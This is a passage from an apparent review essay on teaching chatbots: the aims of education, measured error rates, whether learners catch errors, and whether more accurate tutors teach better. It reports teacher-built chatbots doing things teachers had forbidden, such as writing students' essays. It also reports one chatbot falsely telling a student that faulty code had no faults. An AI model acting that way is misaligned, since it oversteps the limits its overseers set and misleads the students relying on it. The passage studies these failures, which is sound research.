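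Willingham's own evidence also shows that knowledge isn't enough. In a classic experiment, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people had just read a story in which rebels attacking a fortress faced a problem with the same kind of solution, but they still didn't solve the medical problem. When the researchers mentioned that the story might help, almost everyone solved it. The readers had the knowledge they needed and could apply it easily, but they hadn't thought to use it.

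Willingham describes ways to teach this. In one study, business students compared two stories with the same underlying solution, one about international shipping and one about a spring break trip. Two weeks later, they were more likely to use that solution on a new problem than students who had only read the stories. Willingham also says that researchers haven't ruled out general thinking skills, although nobody has a proven way to teach them directly. Character matters too, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* article, because a person may know a great deal but lack what Siegel calls a "critical spirit", the willingness to question a claim.

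Willingham's objection therefore limits the thinking-first view without refuting it. Supporters of the view can keep critical thinking as the goal, but they must also care about factual accuracy. They should also expect a chatbot that teaches reasoning about history to do little for a student's reasoning about chemistry.

### What each aim requires of a chatbot

How much an error matters depends on the aim of education, as three hypothetical chatbot mistakes show. The chatbot dates Mendeleev's first periodic table to 1896 instead of 1869. It says that sodium has two outer electrons. When a student correctly explains why sodium and chlorine combine one to one, it replies that the reasoning is wrong.

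Someone who aims at true belief should object to all three, in proportion to how many false beliefs they create and how much those beliefs matter. On this view, the wrong date is a failure even if nothing else depends on it. Someone who aims at understanding need not worry much about the date but should worry about the electrons, because the student will use the same idea to explain why potassium behaves like sodium and why both react with water.

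If education aims at critical thinking, a chatbot's worst mistake may be to reject a student's correct explanation. A student who is told that sodium has two outer electrons can still reason well from that false information, as Maria did when her answer was wrong. But students whose good reasons are rejected may learn to give them up whenever someone confidently disagrees. Diagnostic errors therefore deserve more weight than a single overall error rate gives them.

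All three aims require some accuracy, but none makes the chatbot's error rate the main measure of its value. Even Goldman would compare tools by what their students come to believe. Elgin would ask what students can explain and how they can use their understanding, and Siegel would ask how well they assess reasons and whether they act on their assessments. A school could set limits on the kinds of error that matter most for its aims, then choose among the tools that meet those limits by assessing the students who use them.

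A school will have different aims on different occasions. Recent philosophical work on understanding offers a useful comparison with walking and driving. It would be foolish never to drive, but also foolish to give up walking because cars are faster. The choice depends on whether the person wants to arrive or needs the exercise, and on whether the town still has pavements, which individual walkers don't control.

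A student who looks up the boiling point of ethanol to set up an experiment mainly needs the right number, so accuracy is almost all that matters. But a student learning why ethanol boils at a higher temperature than propane, a molecule of similar mass, needs practice at working out the explanation. For that student, a chatbot that immediately gives the correct explanation may be less useful than one that asks what holds the molecules together, as long as the chatbot asking the question can recognise a good answer.

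## How often teaching chatbots are wrong, and in what way

Published error rates for teaching chatbots range from about 0.1% to more than 50%. Researchers tested different models and counted different things. Some marked final answers, while others looked for a fault anywhere in a conversation. Some chatbots also had the correct solution to work from, while others had to find it themselves.

### Solving problems

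One of the worst results comes from a trial with nearly one thousand Turkish high-school students in autumn 2023, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Some of the students practised maths with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered about half of the problems correctly, according to The Hechinger Report, or 51% according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Its method was wrong in 42% of cases and its arithmetic in 8%. A calculator like the one Khan Academy gave Khanmigo could have prevented only the arithmetic mistakes.

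GPT-4 did better on a different set of problems. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) gave five ChatGPT models 110 college algebra problems each. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of an older, rule-based algebra tutor, and people checked its comparisons. GPT-4 was also one of the five models tested, and it got 74.5% right. GPT-4o, a newer model, got 97.3%, but the still newer o1-preview got only 85.5%. Error rates therefore depend on both the model and the problems, so a school that teaches other problems can't assume it will see the same rate.

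Evaluators then acted as students, taking 30 problems to each model and asking for questions and hints instead of the answer. The final answer was right in 88.6% of these conversations, but two reviewers who read everything the models had written found, on average, only 56.6% of the conversations free of mistakes. In some, the model reached the right answer despite a wrong intermediate step. In others, it rejected a correct answer from the "student". The reviewers sometimes disagreed, with one passing 22 of o1-preview's 30 conversations and the other passing 15.

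The best models of late 2026 solve far harder problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right (98%) when it could search the web and write programs for the numerical work, and 92% without the web.

The Turkish figure is now a poor guide to how often the strongest chatbots get school maths wrong, but the physics result can't replace it as an error rate for teaching. The researchers' software compared only final numerical answers with those of the physicists who set the problems, so a model could get full marks with an explanation that no student could follow. A school chatbot that runs on a cheaper or older model may also be far less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download,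 got 54% of the same problems right with web access.

### Giving the chatbot the solution

A teaching chatbot doesn't always have to solve the problem itself. When a student submits an answer, the software can send the model the question, the correct solution and the student's attempt. The model then compares the attempt with the solution and explains any difference. This is a form of *grounding*, which means tying a model's output to supplied material. Bastani and colleagues used this method in a second version of their chatbot, which kept its errors to a minimum, according to The Hechinger Report.

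In January 2024, Herklotz and colleagues found faults in 167 (7%) of the 2,389 feedback messages GPT-4 wrote for the mock statistics exam in Munich. One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read every message, and a second checked the ones the first had flagged. They counted anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student, so some of the faults were small. For example, in feedback on a question about cats and dogs, GPT-4 mentioned birds and fish.

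Two of the 38 exam questions accounted for 64 of the faulty messages. In one, GPT-4 kept using numbers from an earlier table after the exam had introduced a new one. In the other, the data recorded only whether a household had any children, and GPT-4 treated this as the number of children. GPT-4 had the right answer both times but misread what the answer referred to. On another question, it gave students the lecturers' formula followed by an explanation of a different, equally valid method.

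GPT-4 made most of its mistakes when students had answered wrongly. About 11% of its messages about wrong answers were faulty, compared with less than 3% of those about right answers, based on figures from Herklotz and colleagues. The students who most needed good feedback were therefore the most likely to get faulty feedback. One likely reason is that GPT-4 explained concepts more often to students who had scored no points, which gave it more chances to explain something badly.

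Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, has a much lower published error rate. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial that Google and the maths platform Eedi ran in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it. The researchers found five factual errors, a rate of 0.1%.

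That figure could be too low. The audit checked for errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, and not in the 2,691 they had approved unchanged. If a tutor approved a draft without noticing a mistake, the audit counted it as correct. The tutors were qualified teachers with long experience, so they probably didn't miss many errors in school maths. But they were deciding whether to send each draft while a student waited, not marking it for accuracy.

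LearnLM's task was also unusually easy. Eedi's questions are multiple-choice, and the platform matches each wrong option to a misconception that would lead a student to choose it. The software gave LearnLM the student's answer and the misconception that probably explained it, so LearnLM didn't have to diagnose the mistake itself. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot with this much help seldom states falsehoods about school maths, but weak evidence about one that has to work out a student's mistake from the student's own writing.

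The two audits measured errors differently, so they don't show that LearnLM is fifty times as accurate as GPT-4. The Munich researchers read every message and counted confusing explanations as well as false ones. LearnLM's count of five covers only factual errors, but its tutors rewrote many drafts for other reasons, most often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had lost patience.

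SmartTest, a chatbot for law students, also had model answers but made mistakes in many more of its conversations. Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane tested it in a criminal law course in 2023 and describe the results in the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*. In the first three rounds, students discussed short scenarios, such as whether somebody was guilty of theft. Alimardani and Jane judged that 40% to 54% of these conversations contained at least one piece of inaccurate or misleading feedback. In two later rounds with simpler questions, such as the maximum reduction in sentence for pleading guilty, the figure was 6% to 27%.

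These are shares of conversations, and any message in a conversation can contain a mistake. If a chatbot made mistakes in 7% of its messages, at random, 52% of conversations with ten chatbot messages would contain at least one (1 − 0.93¹⁰). SmartTest may therefore have made no more mistakes per message than GPT-4 made per answer in the Munich exam.

The difference between SmartTest's rounds is more informative, because Alimardani and Jane judged the feedback themselves in every round. A model answer can cover almost everything a student could correctly write for the sentencing question, but not for a theft scenario, where students may raise other relevant points or argue well for a different conclusion. Supplying the chatbot with a solution therefore probably helps most when a question has only one.

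Alimardani and Jane repeated some of the exchanges in which SmartTest had done badly, using later models such as GPT-4.5, and the results were not consistently better. This doesn't give an overall error rate for the newer models, since the researchers chose only exchanges in which the old one had failed. But SmartTest's replies varied even under identical conditions, so repeating its worst exchanges should have produced some better replies by chance alone, which makes the lack of clear improvement disappointing.

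Models may also fail to use the information they receive. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) deliberately gave five small tutoring models a wrong diagnosis of a student's misconception. The students were simulated, and language models rated whether the tutoring had worked. The tutors were rated no worse with a wrong diagnosis than with a right one. Either the tutors did not use the diagnosis, or the simulated students recovered no matter how badly the tutor misunderstood them, which real students might not do.

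### Chatbots that teachers set up

At many schools and colleges, teachers set up chatbots themselves instead of using ones that researchers have carefully prepared. A teacher writes some instructions, attaches a syllabus or textbook chapter and shares a link. The EduWild collection contains 900 conversations that students and other intended users, all adults, had with 35 such chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. When Liu and colleagues exported the data, most of the chatbots ran on Claude models and the rest on GPT models.

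Liu and colleagues found incorrect content, including wrongly marked answers, in 91 conversations (10.1%). The chatbots skipped a step the teacher had required in 53.8% of conversations, and in 16.6% they did something the teacher had forbidden, such as writing a student's essay.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled most of the conversations. Two researchers had first labelled 45 of them by hand and settled their disagreements, and the model's labels closely matched theirs. This is a reasonable check on the categories as a whole but a weak one for incorrect content, because at a 10% rate, a sample of 45 would contain only four or five examples.

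The categories for missed errors and false errors each applied to no more than 10% of conversations. These percentages don't measure how often the chatbots misjudged work that students showed them, because they include all conversations, and in some the student may not have shown any work. Only eight of the 35 chatbots were mainly for helping people learn, while the others provided information or helped with tasks. More than a quarter of the conversations ended after a single exchange.

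Giving a chatbot extra instructions can reduce its errors, even when the teacher's own instructions stay the same. Liu and colleagues had 200 college students play the intended users of ten chatbots. Half the students used versions with extra instructions, which included keeping to the available evidence, checking calculations and admitting uncertainty. According to the same AI judge, 2.1% of their conversations contained incorrect content, compared with 10.3% for the other half. The chatbots with extra instructions gave away full solutions too early in 9.8% of conversations, compared with 6.0% for the others, but with a hundred people in each group that difference could be due to chance.

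### Missed mistakes and false alarms

A study in German classrooms shows how widely the rates of factual and diagnostic errors can differ. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) had 23 children aged 9 to 13 work on exercises in Scratch, a language in which programs are built from coloured blocks. The children talked to a voice version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received images of their screens. It was instructed to help without revealing the solution.

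The classroom sessions took place in December 2025. A month earlier, Berning, who taught the classes, had tried out the tutor alone in a quiet room. Berning planted a typical mistake in each of 24 programs, described what was going wrong and asked Gemini for help. The researchers judged Gemini's replies in both settings by the same rules, so the two sets of results are comparable:

| Gemini's replies | Quiet room | Classroom |
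|---|---|---|
| Central factual error | 19 of 124 (15%) | 199 of 1,170 (17%) |
| Incorrect instruction | 9 of 124 (7%) | 231 of 1,170 (20%) |
| Missed a mistake that was there | 8 of 45 (18%) | 371 of 555 (67%) |
| Reported a mistake that wasn't there | 6 of 79 (8%) | 48 of 615 (8%) |

Gemini made central factual errors and raised false alarms about as often in both settings, but it missed a much larger share of the mistakes in the classroom. Jacobs and colleagues put that share at 61.5%, or 371 misses in 603 replies. But 48 of those replies were false alarms, with no mistake to miss, and excluding them raises the share to two-thirds.

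Gemini's 371 misses include repeated failures to notice the same mistake. If a child left a block in the wrong place and Gemini failed to notice it in five replies, the researchers counted five misses. Berning did most of the judging, and the researchers don't report how closely their independent judgements agreed. But these weaknesses apply to both columns of the table, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

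Many of the replies that missed a mistake contained no false statement. In one, Gemini said that the child had changed the step size, called this a good idea and asked what happened when the program ran. None of this was false, but Gemini didn't mention a mistake in the program. An audit for factual errors alone would have passed the reply.

The children gave Gemini much less help than Berning had. Their typical message was six words long, and the most common was "yes". In one conversation, a child said "yes" and Gemini told the child that the blocks were correctly nested, although the screen showed they weren't. Children also interrupted, and the microphones picked up other voices. Jacobs and colleagues couldn't tell whether Gemini had misread the screen, misheard the children or failed for some other reason. Whatever the cause, a test in which an adult clearly describes the student's problem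 is likely to overestimate how well a chatbot will diagnose a child's mistakes.

A chatbot tutor that flags mistakes more readily would miss fewer of them but might raise more false alarms. In the only classroom session in which Gemini missed no mistakes, it reported 11 that weren't there, almost a quarter of all the false alarms in the study.

Imran and Bulathwela measured the same trade-off in written maths, using real students' answers that expert raters had labelled. In 61 of these, the student had reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash caught 51 of the 61, but it also failed to accept 6% of the answers that were right and soundly reasoned.

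When flawed reasoning is rare, a 6% false-alarm rate means that most warnings are wrong. Suppose a thousand students get the right answer and 16 of them used flawed reasoning. Gemini would catch about 13 of the 16 but wrongly flag about 59 of the other 984. A teacher who followed up every warning would talk to more than four students whose reasoning was sound for each one who needed help. Two Llama models, which anyone can download, caught about as many of the flawed answers but rejected 32% to 45% of the sound ones. Letting Gemini reason for longer didn't improve its results.

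Teachers can avoid some of this by choosing different numbers. Two questions accounted for 71% of the cases where flawed reasoning led to the right answer. One was (−8) − (−5). A student who subtracts 5 from 8 and then adds a minus sign, because the question has negatives in it, gets −3, which is correct. On (−5) − (−8), the same method also gives −3, but the right answer is 3, so even a chatbot that checks only the answer would mark it wrong.

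*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of maths tutoring conversations with schoolchildren, found that different models often agreed about what a student was struggling with but disagreed with human experts in the same ways. When several models check a student's work and agree, they may therefore all be making the same mistake. The models also tended to diagnose a difficulty when the conversation contained no evidence of one, so a tutor that can reply "I can't tell yet" and ask another question may be more useful than one that always gives a diagnosis.

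The trained experts in that study agreed with one another only modestly. Researchers can reliably count clear errors, such as when Khanmigo rejected Barshay's correct algebra. But if a student writes that 2⁻¹ is −2, one teacher may see a misunderstanding of exponents and another a careless slip, so the error rate researchers report for a chatbot's diagnoses of such mistakes depends partly on which teacher they ask.

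## Whether learners catch a chatbot's errors, and what happens when they do not

A chatbot's errors should do less harm if students notice them. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how much harm the errors do, but they made different comparisons. In one, learners missed most of the errors in a statistics chatbot and did badly on the affected problems, which critics who put accuracy first can cite. In the other, physics students improved after talking to a chatbot that researchers had warned them could be wrong up to 40% of the time. Defenders who put thinking first can cite this result, but the physics chatbot had an advantage that the warning didn't mention.

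### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested a chatbot for introductory statistics in an online course like those on Coursera. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were studying. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

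Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they had more reason to check than students at home usually do. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while participants whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% right on the same problems. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

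The 15% figure may understate how many errors people caught, because they can notice a mistake without reporting it. The practice scores also suggest this. If only the people who reported an error had then answered correctly, the average score would have been at most about 15%. It was 25% to 30%, so some learners who reported nothing must still have found the right answer. The earlier break-even calculation, which assumed that 85% of errors persist, was therefore probably too pessimistic.

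Learners also still had the chatbot during the practice, so anyone who copied a wrong answer lost the mark whether or not the wrong idea lasted. Laboratory research on false facts suggests that some of these ideas would last, but only a later test without the chatbot could show how many. The study was also quasi-experimental, which usually means that learners were not assigned to groups purely at random. Still, other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

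Participants had two main reasons for not checking. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works well for an expert, but a learner who confuses the mean with the median won't notice when a reply makes the same mistake. Others, especially those new to a topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

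People who had little experience with chatbots or whose first language was not English were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. But practice scores fell most among women and people who knew less about the subject. A school that looked only at who reports errors could therefore overlook some of the students whom errors harm most.

Tiffany Li, who led the research, suggests that teachers avoid such chatbots when students are first learning a concept. Students could use them later, once they know the basics and are preparing for a test. That is sensible advice about errors, but it would withhold the chatbot when many students most want an explanation.

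### Why evidence of an error may not be enough

Even people with specialised training miss many errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites research in which medical trainees detected hallucinations with 55% accuracy, and 44.2% in complex clinical cases. If the task was to say whether each answer contained a hallucination, they would have scored about 50% by guessing.

The same paper reports that students most often mention invented citations and made-up information. These errors probably come up most because they are the easiest to catch. A student can search for a book and find that it doesn't exist, but a quick search won't reveal a plausible misuse of a statistical test. A school that asks students what mistakes they have noticed will therefore learn little about the others.

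*How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes two students for whom running the code was not enough to deal with a chatbot's errors, although being able to test code should make errors easier to catch in programming. One student had to repair faulty code. After several failed attempts, the chatbot told the student that the original code had no faults and that the exercise therefore had no solution. The other student ran code that the chatbot said had fixed the problem and got an error message. The message was correct, but the student didn't know enough to understand or use it.

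Questioning the chatbot may not help a student catch an error, because the student can't tell whether it is correcting a real mistake or just agreeing with them, as *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* points out.

### The AI Peer trial

In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to turn a chatbot's unreliability into an advantage. They introduced GPT-4o to 165 physics students as an "AI Peer", a helpful classmate who could be wrong, rather than as a teacher. The students were taking an introductory course at a North American university and had already received more than half a semester of ordinary teaching.

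The researchers used the Force Concept Inventory, a 30-question multiple-choice test of Newton's mechanics. Its wrong options match common misconceptions, such as the idea that a moving object needs a constant push to keep going. Students first took a new version of the test, with different questions about the same concepts. The website then showed them the questions they had got wrong, one at a time, each with a prompt to explain their reasoning.

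The treatment group then discussed the question with the AI for three rounds, while the control group answered a question about a historical figure in physics and discussed that person for three rounds. This part lasted up to 40 minutes, and everyone then took the original test. The researchers excluded students who failed an attention check or rushed the final test, which left 141.

| Group | Before | After | Normalized gain |
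|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed their own mistakes | 50.7% | 73.2% | 47.9% |
| Discussed physics history | 51.5% | 62.7% | 27.6% |

*Normalized gain* is the improvement students made as a share of the improvement possible. A class that rises from 50% to 75% has a gain of 50%, because it improved by 25 of a possible 50 points. The average scores in the table give gains of 46% and 23%. The published figures are slightly higher, probably because Weijers and colleagues averaged the gains of individual students.

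The history group improved by 11 points without discussing the relevant physics with the AI, perhaps because the second test was easier or because students had seen which questions they got wrong and thought about them again. The best estimate of the physics conversations' effect is therefore the 10.5-point difference between the groups' final scores, rather than the treatment group's full 22.5-point improvement.

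### How accurate the AI Peer was

The warning about errors came from a separate test in which GPT-4o answered the first set of questions by itself. It got 59% right when a physicist had described the pictures in words, and 49% when it had to read the pictures. But it didn't have to find the answers when it talked to students, because Weijers and colleagues gave it the question, the correct option, the student's choice and a summary of the student's reasoning in its instructions for each conversation. The same kind of grounding kept GPT-4's error rate fairly low in the Munich statistics exam.

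Six physics graduate students graded all 822 conversations. They found at least one definitely false statement in about 20%, and at least one ambiguous or misleading statement in 36%. The AI explained the key concept clearly in 55% of the conversations, touched on it in 25%, missed it in 9% and got it wrong in 11%. These are serious faults for a physics tutor, but the AI was not wrong 40% of the time.

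Weijers and colleagues then asked whether the AI's mistakes affected what students learned. Each question on the first test had a matching question on the second that tested the same concept, so the researchers could check whether students who got the first one wrong got the second one right after discussing the concept with the AI. Students did so about as often after an inaccurate explanation as after a clear one. The researchers concluded that thinking about and discussing the concept may matter more than whether the AI explains it correctly, though they call this evidence "initial".

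There is reason to doubt that conclusion. An AI that had the correct option could point a student towards it and still explain it badly. The student might then remember the answer and work out a better reason for it. A tutor that also gave the wrong answer could do much more harm.

The researchers also did not choose at random which conversations would contain errors. The AI may have explained some concepts worse than others, and the second test may have had easier questions about those concepts, which would hide the effect of the bad explanations.

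The number of conversations in which the AI got the key concept wrong is also small, at about 93. If students answered around 60% of the matching questions correctly, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points in either direction. It would be wider because the same students took part in several conversations. The researchers could therefore miss a substantial effect of inaccurate explanations.

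Another result suggests that the measure was too crude. The graders thought that students had come away with the wrong idea in 6% of conversations. Weijers and colleagues report that students did about equally well on the second test whatever the graders had recorded, including how students received the explanation. But students who had learned a concept wrongly should have done worse on a question about it. Either the graders misjudged these students, or one multiple-choice question is not enough to tell what a student believes.

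The trial shows that students learn more mechanics from discussing mechanics with an imperfect AI than from discussing the lives of physicists with it, as the control group did. It doesn't show whether accuracy matters, because it didn't compare the same kind of physics conversation with an accurate AI and an inaccurate one. The researchers accept that a more accurate AI might teach better, and they note that a newer model, o3, got 83% of the first test right.

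### What could reconcile the two studies

The results may not conflict. Suppose students score 50% with no help, 65% with a flawed tutor and 80% with a faultless one. The flawed tutor lowers scores by 15 points compared with the faultless one, but raises them by 15 points compared with no help. Li and colleagues made roughly the first comparison, and Weijers and colleagues roughly the second.

The errors also differed. Li and colleagues planted errors relevant to what the learners were practising. The AI Peer's errors were accidental, and many concerned details that a student could ignore and still get the next question right. I think these two differences explain more of the contrast than any difference between the students, but three other explanations are worth considering.

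One difference between the two groups was prior knowledge. The physics students had studied mechanics for weeks and got half the questions right before the conversations began, so they could compare the AI's explanations with their lectures and with the questions they understood. Many of the statistics learners had less to compare a reply with, and the errors most reduced learning among those who knew the least.

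Weijers and colleagues also told students in advance that the AI was fallible, which may have encouraged them to think for themselves. But students accepted the AI's explanation in about 92% of conversations, including those in which they seemed to learn the wrong idea, so the warning didn't lead them to reject much. Every student in the treatment group received the warning, so we can't tell from the trial what would have happened without it.

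The third is that the physics students discussed their own reasoning. A student who has just written that a heavier ball falls faster has a specific claim to defend or revise, whereas a student who asks for help with a practice problem may only want the answer. But writing an explanation can't be the whole reason for the difference, because the history group also had to explain their wrong answers. If explaining their reasoning helped the physics students, the conversation that followed must have contributed too.

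### An experiment that varied the errors

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, came closer to isolating accuracy. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked on twelve maths problems. One group received feedback without errors, one received feedback that was wrong half the time, one received feedback that always contained an error, and one received no feedback.

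Learners whose feedback was always accurate and learners whose feedback was always wrong both improved more than those who received none. Those whose feedback was always wrong also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder about the feedback as a result. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly.

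This fits the idea that errors help when they are easy to detect. People who find a mistake in every message soon stop trusting the messages, but if they find mistakes in only half, they have to judge each message separately. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not prove that the groups differed, and each group had only about 63 people.

Prior knowledge helped learners recognise wrong feedback, but it made no clear difference to how much they learned from it. This is some evidence that prior knowledge does not explain the contrast between the statistics and physics results. The tests before and after also used identical questions, so learners may have improved on those questions without being able to solve new ones.

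The experiment is a poor guide to learning from a chatbot that is wrong 5% or 10% of the time, because no participant had to find one mistake among twenty good explanations.

### Warnings that apply to everything

A common response to errors is a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested one with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo. The students practised solving pairs of linear equations with help from Maddox, a cartoon fox. Some were told three times, in a message, that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw a message that only asked them to read carefully.

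Maddox never made mistakes, because the researchers had written its hints and feedback in advance. The students who saw the warning asked for about 45% more hints than the others, averaging 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. They made errors at about the same rate and took about as long.

Asking Maddox for more hints is an odd way to check whether it is right. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that students may have asked because they wanted to clarify guidance they now doubted, or because the warning made them less sure of themselves. Many students missed the final test because of class cancellations, so the researchers reported no test scores. The warning changed what students did, but it is unknown whether it helped them learn or would have helped them catch a real error.

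Knowing that a tutor is an AI may not make students more critical either. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 programming students two tutoring sessions by text. They described one tutor as human and the other as AI, although the same person wrote both tutors' feedback. The students doubted that an AI could care about them, but reported few consistent differences in how useful the feedback was. With so few students, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

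### Hedged and shorter answers

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answers themselves. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that always sounded uncertain. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

Constant hedging gives learners no clue about which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives a hundred answers, ten of them wrong, and hedges every one. If learners respond by ignoring 30% of its answers at random, on average they avoid three wrong answers but lose 27 right ones. Now suppose it hedges only 16 answers, eight of which are wrong. Learners who ignore all 16 avoid eight wrong answers and lose eight right ones. If they look up those 16 instead, they needn't lose any right answers.

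Li and colleagues similarly recommend more credible signals of uncertainty. They also want designers to keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. Rejecting a doubtful answer helps a student only if they keep trying to learn, for example by opening the textbook.

*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* describes a maths assistant that is meant to tell students when it cannot understand a question, solve it or judge whether their solution is correct. It can do this only if it recognises those cases. If it is confidently wrong about a proof, it will give no warning, and a student who has learned to rely on its warnings may trust the error even more.

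Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners became better at detecting logical errors, perhaps because a contradiction is easier to see when the two statements are close together, but they did not consult other sources more often. Shorter answers are therefore unlikely to help much with a wrong date or definition, which a learner can't detect by reading carefully.

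### Whether practice makes learners more careful

Thinking-first educators hope that students who meet errors will become better at judging what they read. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) offers some support from an experiment with 60 young children. The children first judged ten statements about animals, which were all true for half the children and included some false ones for the rest. They then heard that all "zorpies", a kind of cartoon alien, have exactly three eyes under their glasses, and could check up to 20 zorpies before deciding whether to believe it.

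Children who had heard only true statements checked an average of 2.17 zorpies, while those who had heard some false ones checked 6.63. In a second experiment, children checked more when a larger share of the earlier statements had been false. The claim that every zorpie had a third eye was true, so the extra checking did not change the answer. But if four of the 20 zorpies had lacked a third eye, a child who checked two at random would have had a 37% chance of finding an exception, and a child who checked seven would have had an 85% chance.

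This supports the worry that people stop checking a source that has always been right. It also shows why a chatbot's accidental errors may not teach anyone to check. The children knew enough about animals to recognise the false statements, judging more than eight in ten correctly, and they could check a zorpie with one tap and get a clear answer. A student who asks a chatbot about regression may recognise none of its errors, and checking a single claim in a textbook could take half an hour.

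A teacher can try to recreate the children's situation by planting errors. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, did this in courses where 115 children and teenagers built their own chatbots. Students wrote their chatbot's purpose, personality and rules, then tested it. A separate model graded these instructions for clarity, detail and coherence. If any grade was low, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but materially wrong. Students weren't shown that this was happening and couldn't turn it off. The false replies stopped once the instructions were good enough.

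Middle and high school students rated their own awareness of hallucinations higher after the course. But the survey asked them to agree or disagree with statements such as "I can identify when a chatbot provides a hallucinated (made-up) answer", and did not test whether they could identify one. The study had no comparison group, and the students also had lessons on hallucinations, so the planted errors may not have caused the change.

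The design could also mislead students into thinking that clear instructions prevent false answers, because in this course vague instructions led to false replies and clear ones ended them. A well-written question can still get a false answer outside the course. One middle school student added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information. The student believed that this had helped a lot because the words "double check the information" then appeared in the chatbot's displayed reasoning, although those words don't prove that it checked anything.

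Awareness of errors also did not always affect what students built. On a scale from 1 to 3, middle school students set their chatbots' confidence at an average of 2.62, so most sounded very confident. High school students chose 2.29 on average and made their chatbots more open about their limits. Middle school students designed ten of their 34 hobby chatbots to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student called both a science chatbot and a deliberately false one "pretty trustworthy" because each did what it was meant to do. These students understood that a chatbot can be confidently wrong, but they used "trustworthy" to mean working as intended rather than accurate.

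The youngest children in the project used a version called ToyTalk, which turned a photograph of a favourite toy into a talking character. Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) explain in *If My Toy Could Talk* that teachers could make the toy state false facts in selected replies, instead of waiting for it to make a mistake. When a toy didn't behave as the children expected, they usually corrected it, persisted and tested it again, but few changed its settings. Such persistence is encouraging in children aged seven to nine, but many of the surprises concerned the toy's character or memory, and a child who knows that a toy rabbit has the wrong name may still believe a false claim it makes about volcanoes.

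Direct teaching may work better than leaving students to discover errors. In a controlled experiment with 116 students aged 13 to 15, some attended a workshop on how language models work and fail, with practical advice on questioning them. Two days later, during science tasks, these students judged more accurately than the others whether a chatbot's answers were correct, and asked more follow-up questions. Their ratings of their own skill did not predict how well they did, which is another reason to be cautious about the survey results from the chatbot-building course.

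Whether such skills last is less certain. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake, then discussing their judgements with an AI system. The conversations reduced their belief in false stories but did not give them a lasting ability to spot new ones. The researchers told MIT News that an AI can work "as a coach, versus as a crutch", depending on how it converses. Participants were checking the news with the AI's help, not checking the AI itself, so the result doesn't directly test the thinking-first argument. But it suggests that students whose chatbot points out its own mistakes could follow every correction and still miss the next error that nobody points out.

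## Whether more accurate tutors produce more learning

Removing a chatbot's errors does little to teach a student who only copies its answers. To find out what students have learned, researchers need an *unaided test*, which students take without the chatbot. Many trials of AI tutors now include such a test, but few compare a more accurate tutor with a less accurate one.

### Hints and correct solutions in Turkey

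Bastani and colleagues' trial in Turkey, in which GPT-4 solved about half of the maths problems, did make that comparison. Teachers of grades nine to eleven first reviewed a lesson their classes had already had. Each class then practised in one of three randomly assigned ways: with a plain version of the chatbot, with a version designed as a tutor, or with only notes and a textbook. Everyone then took a test without AI. The researchers did this for four topics, with 90 minutes of practice on each.

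According to The Hechinger Report, students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% lower on the test. A student who would have scored 60 out of 100 without the chatbot would have scored about 50 with it. Students with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems, but their test scores only matched those of students without AI.

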